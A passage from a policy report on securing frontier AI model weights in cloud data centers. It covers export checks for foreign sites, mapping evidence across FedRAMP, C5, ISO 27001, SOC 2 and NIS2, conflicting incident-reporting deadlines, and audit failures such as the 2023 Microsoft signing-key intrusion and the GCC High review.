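The example developer has only three customers, so it can prepare more cheaply. It should be able to switch off each customer separately, and its contracts should require the agency and the contractor to keep a current list of users who are foreign persons. It should then hold a drill in which the provider cuts off the bank within an hour while the Virginia site keeps running. The drill fails if the two sites share an account system that staff can only switch off as a whole.

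The developer needs to make the same preparations for its own staff. If the only two people who run its key service in Frankfurt are German, a similar order would lock them both out. At least two people not affected by the order should be able to take over from Virginia.

### Checking Frankfurt and Abu Dhabi

Suppose a new customer in Abu Dhabi asks the developer to put eight servers there. Before any weights leave Virginia, the developer should make the following checks for both Abu Dhabi and Frankfurt.

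| Check | Frankfurt | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Has the government sent the developer or provider a letter about this model? | Ask both companies on the day of the transfer | The same |
| How would the unenforced diffusion rule treat the weights? | No license if the provider is American and the site meets the security conditions | The same for an American provider; presumption of denial for a site run by G42 |
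| May the operator have the chips? | Yes, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country | Find the operator's exact legal name on the approved list, or see its license |
| Who could read the weights? | List everyone by citizenship and US residence, including remote support staff | The same, including the local partner's staff |
| Where could the weights go next? | Block automatic backups to other countries | The same |
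| Who has tested the site? | An independent assessor, under the hosting contract | Commission new tests; chip tracking is not a substitute |
| What happens if permission ends? | Serve the bank from Virginia, if its rules allow | Agree in advance who erases the servers, and by when |

Developers can easily forget to check where backups are stored. A developer may approve a transfer to Germany without knowing that the provider's storage service copies every new file to a third country. That copy would be an unreviewed reexport and would be missing from the inventory.

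The developer should withhold the decryption key until someone has signed off on every row. It can then go ahead with Frankfurt if the site meets SL3 and the landlord accepts the rules on opening servers. An American export license wouldn't resolve the European disputes over American control of cloud services.

Abu Dhabi is a worse choice at present. If Core42 ran the site, its approval to receive chips could lapse four months from now. If one of the eight American companies ran it, that deadline wouldn't apply, but the developer would still have to protect eight more copies of the weights in a new building with new staff. The region is also at war. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reported that the UAE had intercepted hundreds of missiles. If staff had to abandon the building, any servers still running would hold readable weights with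 nobody guarding them.

The developer should offer to serve the new customer from Virginia instead. No weights or chips would have to move, and under the bureau's published opinions, remote use isn't an export. The contract should still allow for a sudden suspension, because the June directive treated remote use as an export.

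## Using one body of evidence for several regimes

The provider in the example now owes evidence to FedRAMP, to a German bank that wants a C5 report and to an NIS2 authority. It probably also has to maintain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. Many of the questions overlap. For example, five assessors may each ask who can enter the server room. The provider can save a lot of work by testing each control once and reusing the result, as long as it tracks where one scheme requires more than another.

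### Choosing one catalog

The provider should pick one catalog as its master list and map the other schemes to it. SP 800-53 is the natural choice because the provider already needs it for Rev5 and RAND adapted its 262 SL3 controls from it. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* draws on an edition of the catalog that NIST publishes in OSCAL, a format that software can read and compare.

A mapping lists the nearest equivalent of each control in another scheme. Open Security Architecture's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5 Control Catalogue* maps SP 800-53 to dozens of frameworks, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIS2 and DORA. It doesn't cover C5, though it does cover IT-Grundschutz, a standard from the same German office that readers could mistake for C5. The office publishes its own tables matching C5 to ISO/IEC 27001, so the provider could go from SP 800-53 to ISO and then to C5. But errors add up over two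 steps. If 90 percent of the matches in each table are sound, and the errors are unrelated, only about 81 percent of the combined matches will be sound. For the controls that matter most, somebody should read the C5 criteria directly.

Mappings also go out of date. On October 13, 2026, FedRAMP changed the SP 800-53 controls listed beside 40 of its 46 Key Security Indicators. The provider should therefore record which version of each document it used.

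Each piece of evidence should be a structured record. For a destroyed drive, the record might include the serial number, site, date, method, witness and SP 800-53 code, along with the schemes it supports and what it leaves unproven for each scheme. FedRAMP requires JSON, a common data format, wherever it has published a template. The provider can export the same records for its C5 and SOC 2 auditors. The provider needs to guard these records because a list of every failed test would be very useful to someone trying to steal the model weights.

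### Ten controls against five schemes

The table rates how far each scheme requires the ten controls that the developer and provider divided between them earlier. The ratings are illustrative, based on published mappings and the schemes' own requirements, and no scheme has endorsed them. "Full" means the scheme requires the control in roughly the form the weights need. "Partial" means it requires a weaker or narrower version, or makes the control optional. "Gap" means a provider can pass without the control. The FedRAMP column assumes a Rev5 Class C certification.

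| Control | FedRAMP | C5 | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the doors and log visitors | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Screen technicians | Full | Full | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Update firmware and restrict remote consoles | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Patch the operating system and serving software | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Require two people to approve an export of weights | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
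| Keep the encryption keys with the developer | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Cap outgoing traffic | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Watch access logs and respond to alarms | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Check that the weights arrived unaltered | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Destroy failed drives | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
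| Full / partial / gap | 6 / 3 / 1 | 6 / 3 / 1 | 5 / 4 / 1 | 4 / 5 / 1 | 5 / 4 / 1 |

Of the 50 entries, 26 are full matches, 19 are partial and five are gaps. All the full matches are for ordinary controls that any data center needs. The four controls most specific to weights (two-person approval, developer-held keys, the traffic cap and the check on arrival) have no full matches in their 20 entries. A provider could pass all five schemes and still have little evidence about those four controls, which are the ones a developer worries about most.

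The partial ratings have different causes. SOC 2 treats background checks as something for auditors to consider, and the NIS2 rules require them only as far as feasible. All five schemes call for careful management of encryption keys, but none requires that the customer always hold them. C5 comes closest because it calls for only the customer to know the keys, though it allows agreed exceptions. Every scheme restricts network connections in some way, but none limits how much data may leave. Providers can also largely choose which files they check for tampering.

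These ratings involve judgment. A more generous rater could count two-person approval as a partial match, because the schemes generally encourage companies to separate duties among staff. A salesperson could then describe the same table as showing 52 percent coverage (full matches only), 90 percent (full and partial matches) or 100 percent (with two-person approval also counted as partial), without any change to the servers.

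A test showing that the developer holds the keys would meet most of SOC 2's requirement on keys, but a clean SOC 2 report doesn't establish who holds them. The provider should therefore test the strictest version of each control and reuse that result for the weaker ones. Nine sets of evidence, one for each control except two-person approval, could then cover the 45 entries in which a scheme has a requirement, though some schemes will also require additional evidence, such as a written encryption policy.

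### Reusing whole assessments

A mapping is the provider's own work, and an assessor can reject it. In a few cases a scheme formally accepts another scheme's assessment.

FedRAMP's Class A is the clearest example of reusing evidence. FedRAMP accepts a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report, an earlier FedRAMP Rev5 or FedRAMP Ready assessment, or an assessment from GovRAMP, a similar program for state and local governments. ISO/IEC 27001 and C5 aren't on the list, so the Frankfurt paperwork doesn't help here. An applicant using SOC 2 must submit the complete report and, where one exists, a letter covering the months since the audit period ended. It must also address 24 further rules, including seven of the Key Security Indicators, and FedRAMP warns that writing only "see SOC 2 report" is not particularly helpful. For Class B and above, the applicant also needs a FedRAMP assessment.

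An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is useful evidence of NIS2 compliance, but European authorities don't have to accept it as proof. The European Commission based its detailed NIS2 requirements partly on that standard and says that international standards can help a company demonstrate compliance.

At the second level of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR program, an auditor adds the alliance's cloud controls to a SOC 2 examination or an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, so one audit produces two results. STAR for AI, which the alliance launched in October 2025, applies the same idea to its AI Controls Matrix. At the first level, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire. At launch, the second level required an automated check of those answers and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI. That standard covers much more than security, so a STAR for AI listing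 isn't evidence that testers have tried to steal the weights.

### Inheriting controls from the provider

A developer whose service runs on a certified cloud can inherit controls such as building guards, which means it cites the provider's assessment as its own evidence instead of proving them again. It can inherit only the controls that the provider operates.

In the example, the developer rents bare machines and can inherit four of the ten controls outright: door access, technician screening, firmware and consoles, and drive destruction. Three more are joint, so it inherits the provider's part and must prove its own. It must prove the remaining three (patching, two-person approval and key management) by itself. If it used a managed service, it could inherit six controls and share the other four, but it would depend much more on the provider's staff.

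Inheritance from the host is almost unavoidable under FedRAMP 20x. None of the SP 800-53 controls that FedRAMP lists alongside its Key Security Indicators comes from the families on physical protection or storage media. A developer's 20x package may therefore contain very little about physical access or drive disposal, and a reader has to find that evidence in the host's certification. That certification must also cover the location the developer uses, so a developer hosting weights in Frankfurt cannot inherit from a FedRAMP certification that covers only Virginia.

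OpenAI has used both routes. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its own FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform. In June, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that OpenAI's models had FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4 and 5 approval inside an Amazon service for government customers. Approval of a model inside Amazon's service is evidence about the copies Amazon runs there, not about a checkpoint on OpenAI's training cluster.

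### Why matching words can mislead

Two schemes can word a requirement almost identically and still require different work. For example, both may say that "the provider destroys failed drives," but one auditor may check only the sites in Virginia and the other only those in Frankfurt. A drive sent from Frankfurt to a repair shop in a third city may be outside the scope of both audits.

The depth of testing also varies, but a mapping would show both a limited test and a thorough one as a full match. Suppose the provider discards 200 drives a year and one goes missing. An auditor who checks the records of 25 drives chosen at random has a 12.5 percent chance of picking the missing one. A program that compares every serial number with the inventory would find it almost immediately.

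Differences in frequency cause similar trouble. The NIS2 rules require independent reviews "at planned intervals", a SOC 2 report covers a period that may have ended months ago, and a 20x check might run every night. If somebody raised the cap on outgoing traffic last week, only the nightly check would be likely to reveal it.

An audit labeled "AI" may not include new tests. For all six audit and assurance controls in its AI matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of cloud providers to follow the same steps as in its ordinary cloud matrix. Providers can therefore easily reuse evidence from a cloud audit, but an AI audit of those controls adds nothing to it. The alliance does add AI-specific steps for other controls, such as those on secure software development.

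The provider can deal with most of this by adding four columns to its mapping: the sites covered, how the tester chose the sample, the date of the last test, and what remains unproven. If the last column is empty for every control, an assessor should assume that the provider didn't fill it in honestly.

### One theft and six deadlines

The schemes conflict most over incident reporting, because a company can't reuse one report when the deadlines, recipients and triggers all differ. Suppose staff find a suspected copy of the weights on a server that shouldn't have one at 09:00 on Monday, February 1, 2027. The table assumes everyone involved learns of it at once, immediately recognizes it as reportable and works in the same time zone. It also assumes the affected service has a Class C certification and already follows FedRAMP's new rules.

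| Regime | Who reports | First report due | What follows | When no report is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | The company whose certified service is affected | Monday, 10:00 (Tuesday for the two mildest ratings) | Updates every six hours in serious cases | Federal customer data is probably unaffected |
| Defense contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 | The contractor | Thursday, 09:00 | Images of affected systems kept for 90 days | No controlled information, or system holding it, is affected |
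| NIS2 | The provider, and the landlord if someone got past its physical security | Tuesday, 09:00 | Fuller notice by Thursday, 09:00; final report a month after that notice | The service offered in the EU is unaffected |
| DORA | The bank | Four hours after it classifies the incident as major, normally by Tuesday, 09:00 | Second report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month later | The incident isn't major for the bank |
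| EU Code of Practice | The developer, if it signed | Saturday, February 6 | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Arguable if nobody has been harmed |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Tuesday, February 16 | The developer may amend its report | Nobody has been killed or injured |

The FedRAMP deadline depends on the class of certification and the severity of the incident. *Incident Evaluation and Communication* gives a Class D service 15 minutes for a serious incident and a Class B service six hours. A provider that doesn't promptly estimate the severity must assume the worst rating. Providers that haven't moved to the new rules follow the older *Incident Communications Procedures* (2025), which allows one hour in every case. Existing Rev5 services have a grace period until June 1, 2027.

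The clocks also start at different moments. FedRAMP's starts when the company decides that the incident is reportable. NIS2's starts when the company becomes "aware" of a significant incident, which the European Commission says happens once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty". A provider that needs until 14:00 to confirm the copy could therefore send its NIS2 warning as late as 14:00 on Tuesday. It should record when and why it made each decision, because regulators may suspect that it delayed to gain time.

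Which reports are due depends on which server the thief copied the weights from. If the thief read the memory of a Virginia server that serves the civilian agency, FedRAMP's deadline applies, and the defense clause may also apply if the contractor used that server for controlled information. If the thief used a Frankfurt server, the provider has to warn its NIS2 authority, and the bank has to decide whether the incident is major for its own business.

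Suppose the thief took a late checkpoint from a storage system in Virginia that no customer uses. The agency's data, the contractor's information and the bank's service are all untouched, and the provider's European service probably is too. SB 53 doesn't apply either, because nobody has been hurt. The law's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only incidents that already count as critical. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline for safety incidents to 72 hours.

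The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explicitly lists the exfiltration of model weights among the breaches that signatories must report within five days, even if they only reasonably suspect one. However, the reporting commitment concerns "serious incidents", which the AI Act defines by harms such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority. A developer could therefore argue that a theft that has not yet harmed anybody is not a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* also finds that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The argument against reporting is weak, given that the Code names model weights, but even if somebody stole the entire model, the only report due might be one that the developer had volunteered to make by signing the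 Code.

The reports can also conflict with each other. The contractor's report may describe controlled technical information that the provider can't lawfully send to a German authority. A regulator that receives two different accounts a few days apart may ask which was true. The provider should therefore keep a single timeline of the incident, draw every report from it, and have a lawyer check what leaves the country. The hosting contract should require the provider to warn the developer within about 30 minutes, because the developer's own certified service may have only an hour to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) suggests rehearsing against the new deadlines. A useful rehearsal would start outside working hours and record when each first report was ready to send.

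### Whether governments should merge the schemes

One reason to harmonize requirements is that duplication wastes effort. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. In the first hours after a theft, the staff filling in reports are often the ones who should be investigating. Repeated audits also take money that a provider could spend on better controls, and they burden smaller companies most.

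Governments have made some progress in aligning their reporting rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal where a company could report once under NIS2, DORA and several other laws, but the proposal is not yet law. Britain's cybersecurity bill has the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines as NIS2. California can accept a federal report in place of a state one if the federal rule is at least as strict.

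The case for keeping the schemes separate is that they protect different things. FedRAMP protects agencies' data, DORA protects banks, and SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes. FedRAMP justifies the differences between its own classes in the same way, arguing that a small incident in a Class D service could do catastrophic damage to the government. A deadline that suits such a service would be too strict for a company that edits marketing copy. Governments that negotiate a common standard may also settle for what the least demanding of them will accept, as happened when the sovereignty rules were dropped from the European cloud scheme.

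Assessors who audit separately can also catch one another's mistakes. If three independent assessors each have a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 66 percent. If two of them accept the first one's report, the chance stays at 30 percent. This benefit depends on the assessors doing separate tests, because three firms that read the same policy document add very little to one another's findings.

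The best compromise is to standardize forms, definitions and evidence formats, and let each authority set its own thresholds and make its own decisions. The common definition of an incident should include unauthorized copying of model weights, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. Otherwise, providers would not have to report copying that has yet to cause harm, even with a single reporting portal. The example provider can apply the same principle now by reusing evidence for doors, patches and drives, and paying for a second, independent test of the four controls that none of the five schemes fully covers.

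## What certificates miss and how audits have failed

A provider can hold every certificate described so far and still lose a developer's model weights. Sometimes the scheme has no rule about the weak point, and sometimes the people applying the rule accept a poor answer.

### Controls designed for ordinary data centers

In its February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the security needs of a data center for training advanced models. The standards included SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, two NIST risk frameworks and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices. The foundation assumed a site that one company owns and uses alone. It found that the standards work well in ordinary data centers and that many of their controls are still essential, but that the standards were not written with AI training in mind.

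Traffic inside the cluster is the clearest example of what certificates miss. Defenders usually inspect data where it enters or leaves a network. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between the chips at very high speed, with no device in between that could inspect it. An intruder who reaches that internal network may be able to move around unnoticed.

The table lists the six main gaps the foundation found. The last two columns are a judgment based on its findings and the controls described in earlier sections.

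| Gap | What an overlay could require now | What needs new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic inside the cluster | A separate network for each cluster, with strict limits at its edge | Ways to inspect and block traffic between chips |
| Management plane | The strictest access rules on the site, and an isolated network | Very little |
| Hardware and firmware | Vetting of firmware makers, and rules for testing updates | Chips that protect weights even if the server is compromised |
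| Checkpoints | The same protection as the finished model, with checks for tampering | Nothing |
| Detection and response | Definitions of AI incidents, and a rehearsed plan for each | Monitoring that keeps up with the cluster |
| Emanations (signals that equipment gives off and a spy could read) | Shielding rules borrowed from classified buildings | Little, but the shielding is expensive |

An overlay could therefore close the gaps for checkpoints and the management plane fairly quickly, because the technology exists and the standards require too little. But it can't require an inspection device that nobody makes. Even with better detection technology, staff may hesitate to disconnect a cluster to contain an intruder, because doing so wastes very expensive computing time. An overlay could specify in advance who may give that order.

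*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published for comment in July, also finds that AI data center security lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices of its own. It gives particular attention to firmware because malicious code there runs beneath the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation. It warns that if the system doesn't clear a GPU's memory properly, the GPU may still hold one customer's data when the next customer starts using it.

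Neither document would be enough for the Frankfurt site in the running example. The foundation assumed a single company in the building, but Frankfurt has a landlord, a provider and a developer. Guo and Tomlinson consider shared sites but leave the building, staff and supply chain to separate work.

### The signing key that Microsoft should have retired

In May 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading email in Microsoft's cloud, including that of the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP had authorized the government service that the group broke into.

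The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts. It explains how the group got in without stealing a password. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The email service checks the signature and admits whoever presents the token. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could make its own tokens.

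That key was for consumer accounts and should have opened only consumer mailboxes. However, Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that distinguished them. As a result, Exchange Online, its email service for organizations, accepted tokens signed with either kind of key, and the group could use the stolen one to open almost any mailbox on the service.

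Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its business keys automatically but its consumer keys by hand. In 2021, it stopped replacing the consumer keys after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm to alert staff when an old key was still in use.

The State Department noticed unusual access to its email on June 15, and the next day it received warnings from an alert its own staff had written. The alert depended on a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license, so an agency with the cheaper license couldn't have set up the same alert.

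The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large cloud companies already had controls that could have blocked or exposed the attack. Google, for example, records many of its credentials in a database when it issues them, so it can recognize one it never issued.

Microsoft revoked the key, fixed the flaw, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. It also investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, but by March 2024 it still didn't know how the group had obtained the key, partly because it lacked the necessary logs. In September 2023 it publicly named a crash file as the most probable source, although it had not found any crash file containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but didn't correct its public statement until March 2024. Microsoft called the errors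 "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause couldn't judge the remaining risk.

The company did cooperate fully with the review, and in November 2023 it announced a broad security program, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credits the company with "significant effort" to replace outdated technology. Joyce served on the board, so his praise carries some weight, but he wrote only months after the program began.

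For anyone who relies on certificates, the Cyber Safety Review Board's most important finding was that the government's own compliance requirements didn't consistently call for sound key management or token issuance. The Board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine older authorizations and hold special reviews of services in especially serious cases. It also wanted FedRAMP to require providers to give customers logs of access to sensitive data, including the provider's own access, at no extra cost.

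A forged token could defeat the storage controls in the example in the same way. The system would treat the thief's request as genuine, so the thief wouldn't have to break any encryption. Attestation should protect the 20 serving copies, since the key service also checks the machine. The other 33 copies are more exposed if people unlock them by logging in through the provider's identity system, so the developer should give its key system a separate login that the provider can't issue.

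### The missing diagrams at GCC High

The second case, which involves no known theft, is FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud office services for sensitive government work. ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft evaluated it, and the application reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft replied that this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where it encrypted and decrypted the data. Members of the review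 team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

The exchange continued for three years. In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft it would have to start again. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft. Her department had been using GCC High for years and couldn't easily give it up.

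A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team examined only two of the many services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft looked for software flaws and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. The team explained in writing that a refusal would affect agencies already using the service.

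The companies and officials involved dispute much of this account:

- Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", had never received the team's critical findings and had met the conditions. Its representative, John Bergin, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams and called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". When a reporter read him the findings, he said they were "pretty damning".
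- Kratos, the second of Microsoft's two assessors, said that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams and that it would never approve a product it couldn't fully examine.
- Rogers, who joined Microsoft in 2025, stands by her evaluation. Microsoft said that her hiring had no connection with the decision.
- The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, didn't answer questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide.

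Bergin has a point about the diagrams, because FedRAMP should have published a standard before the first application if it wanted a particular level of detail. But reviewers did send Microsoft a template, and the second team set the diagrams aside and still couldn't get a clear picture. After more than four years, the reviewers couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, and an agency that looked only for the word "authorized" wouldn't have known that. The evidence doesn't show that GCC High was insecure.

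It later became public that the security plan Microsoft gave the Justice Department didn't mention the engineers in China who helped maintain the service. Microsoft says it told department officials about foreign engineers before 2020, but a Justice Department employee said officials learned of the arrangement from the press.

### Would FedRAMP 20x have helped?

FedRAMP 20x relies heavily on automated checks, which might prevent similar failures, but it isn't yet open to self-hosted services. Microsoft would therefore still have needed Rev5, as the provider in the example does. The automated evidence comes from services built on top of the host, while the host's own staff and machines have the closest access to the weights.

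Cloud providers pay the firms that assess them for FedRAMP. Microsoft's two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they couldn't get the full picture of GCC High, according to a former reviewer. Both recommended it anyway, ProPublica reports. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share doubts that they didn't want to raise with clients or put in official reports. Kratos denies that its conversations with FedRAMP were a back channel.

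Private warnings are better than silence, but agencies that read only the official reports would never see them. The General Services Administration says that assessors should report such problems formally, and that being paid by the client creates no inherent conflict for professionals who meet its expectations. It can also punish weak work, as when FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective plan that could have cost the firm its accreditation. That threat gives assessors a reason to be strict, but the risk of losing a client as large as Microsoft is more immediate.

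Under FedRAMP 20x, the applicant still chooses and pays the assessor. Automation helps a little because failed checks are recorded automatically, so nobody needs the courage to report them. But the applicant also designs the checks. It would be more effective for FedRAMP to assign the assessor and collect the fee. Even then, an applicant could mislead an honest assessor. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee for allegedly hiding a cloud product's defects from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, says it reported the matter itself.

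**Narrow scope.** An assessor of Microsoft's government email service had little reason to examine a consumer signing key. The scope under 20x includes anything likely to affect federal data, but Microsoft would probably still have left the key out, because it didn't know about the flaw that connected the key to the government service.

An assessor could have found the connection with a different kind of test, by signing a harmless token with a consumer key, presenting it to the business email service and checking that the service refused it. FedRAMP 20x requires automated management of keys and other secrets, but a company could meet that requirement for every key on its list without testing whether a service refuses keys from another system.

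**Evidence from a single date.** Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional audits rely on snapshots, although AI data centers change constantly. If someone relaxes a setting for three weeks in a year, an inspection on one random day has about a 6 percent chance of catching it. A daily check would catch it within a day.

More frequent checks wouldn't have made much difference in the Exchange Online case. The signing key was overdue for retirement for more than two years, so an annual audit would have found it if anyone had put it on the list of things to check.

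GCC High spread through the government while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, and by the end the reviewers felt they had no real choice but to approve it. Because 20x doesn't require a sponsoring agency, FedRAMP can now decide before any agency depends on a service. But an agency can still become dependent later. If it starts with a Class A service and uses it daily for a year, it may be very reluctant to switch it off, even if the provider is struggling to reach Class C.

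FedRAMP's small size makes thorough review harder. ProPublica reported that it had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Automated evidence saves reviewers time, but someone still has to study unusual results and be willing to say no to a very large supplier.

The example developer could end up in the same position. Today it can refuse to send its weights to Frankfurt without losing much. Once the bank depends on the service, the developer will be tempted to accept almost any explanation for a failed test. Spare capacity in Virginia would make it easier to refuse.

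### Does certification prevent breaches?

Nobody has good evidence on how much certification reduces breaches. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared American security regimes for industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They couldn't say which regimes produce the best security, because there is too little public data on how well the regulated companies perform.

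Simple comparisons of reported breaches would mislead anyway. Suppose 1,000 certified companies report 20 breaches and 1,000 uncertified ones report 30. Certification seems to help only modestly. But if the certified companies notice and report 80 percent of their breaches and the others only 40 percent, the true numbers are 25 and 75. Comparisons could also overstate the benefit of certification, since careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate.

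There is better evidence that independent checks make companies follow the rules. The US health department at first relied mainly on health care organizations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organizations lacked basic protections for electronic records. Pentagon contractors also vouched for their own security, and audits in 2019 found missing multifactor logins and poor protection of controlled information.

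Outside checks can also be poor. Mitch and colleagues cite tests of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards. Some scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The same could happen under 20x, because an automated check that overlooks a problem will keep overlooking it in each nightly run.

A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a provider does the ordinary things the scheme tests. The Exchange Online breach shows that a certified service can still fail badly, but one case can't show how often that happens or how many other attacks the same controls stopped.

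### RAND's four models for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity, and proposed four ways to improve security at companies that develop advanced AI.

| Model | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes security rules mandatory for developers of high-risk models, with inspections, government attack tests and fines | High | High | High |
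| Authorization for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP covers developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers form a consortium, agree on standards and pay for outside audits | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures and receive intelligence, testing and help with vetting staff | Low | Low | Low |

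These ratings are informed judgments, not measurements. The paper doesn't recommend one model for every situation, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think advanced AI is and how much they trust the market.

Extending FedRAMP would be the quickest way to create binding rules, because the program already exists and wouldn't need a new law. But it would keep the weaknesses that the GCC High review exposed, and a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government. An industry consortium could write practical rules, because its members know the technology. But the electricity industry tried voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. The industry's own standards body eventually asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005.

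The case for mandatory standards is strongest for models whose theft would endanger the public, because the developer would bear only part of the harm. The usual objection is that strict rules could slow American companies or keep small ones out of the market. Regulators can also write bad rules or fail to update good ones. Mitch and colleagues report that the chemical industry's regulator left its cybersecurity guidance unchanged for more than a decade. Limiting the rules to the few companies with the most dangerous models would reduce most of these problems and make real inspections possible. The American health privacy law, by contrast, covers more than a million organizations, and at one point the government had only 60 investigators to enforce it.

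All four models are aimed mainly at developers, so none of them alone establishes who checks the cloud provider. If Congress adopts mandatory standards, it should let inspectors enter and test any data center that holds a covered model, whoever owns the building. Otherwise, the developer in the example would be responsible for servers in Virginia that neither it nor the government had a right to inspect.

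### Questions for a certified provider

Before sending any weights, the developer should put these questions to the provider and ask to see the evidence behind each answer:

1. Which systems can issue a login that our storage or servers will accept, and did the assessor test all of them? A complete answer includes systems built for other customers.
2. How old is your oldest active signing key, and what happens if nobody replaces it on time? The provider should be able to show a test alarm.
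3. Where exactly do you decrypt our weights between storage and the GPU? If the provider can't draw the route, it can't know that every part is protected.
4. Which logs would show one of your own employees reading our files, how long do you keep them, and do they cost extra? For signing keys, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping logs for at least two years after a key expires.
5. What did your assessor ask for and not receive? The developer should ask the assessor too, without the provider in the room, and the provider should release the assessor from any duty of confidentiality that would prevent an honest answer.
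6. What conditions or warnings came with your certification? The developer should read any cover report, because the public listing may show only that the service passed.
7. Which important check failed most recently, and who noticed? A provider that can't name one probably isn't testing very hard.
8. If you lost your certification tomorrow, how would we get our weights out and confirm that you had erased every copy? The two companies should rehearse this with a dummy file while the developer can still walk away.
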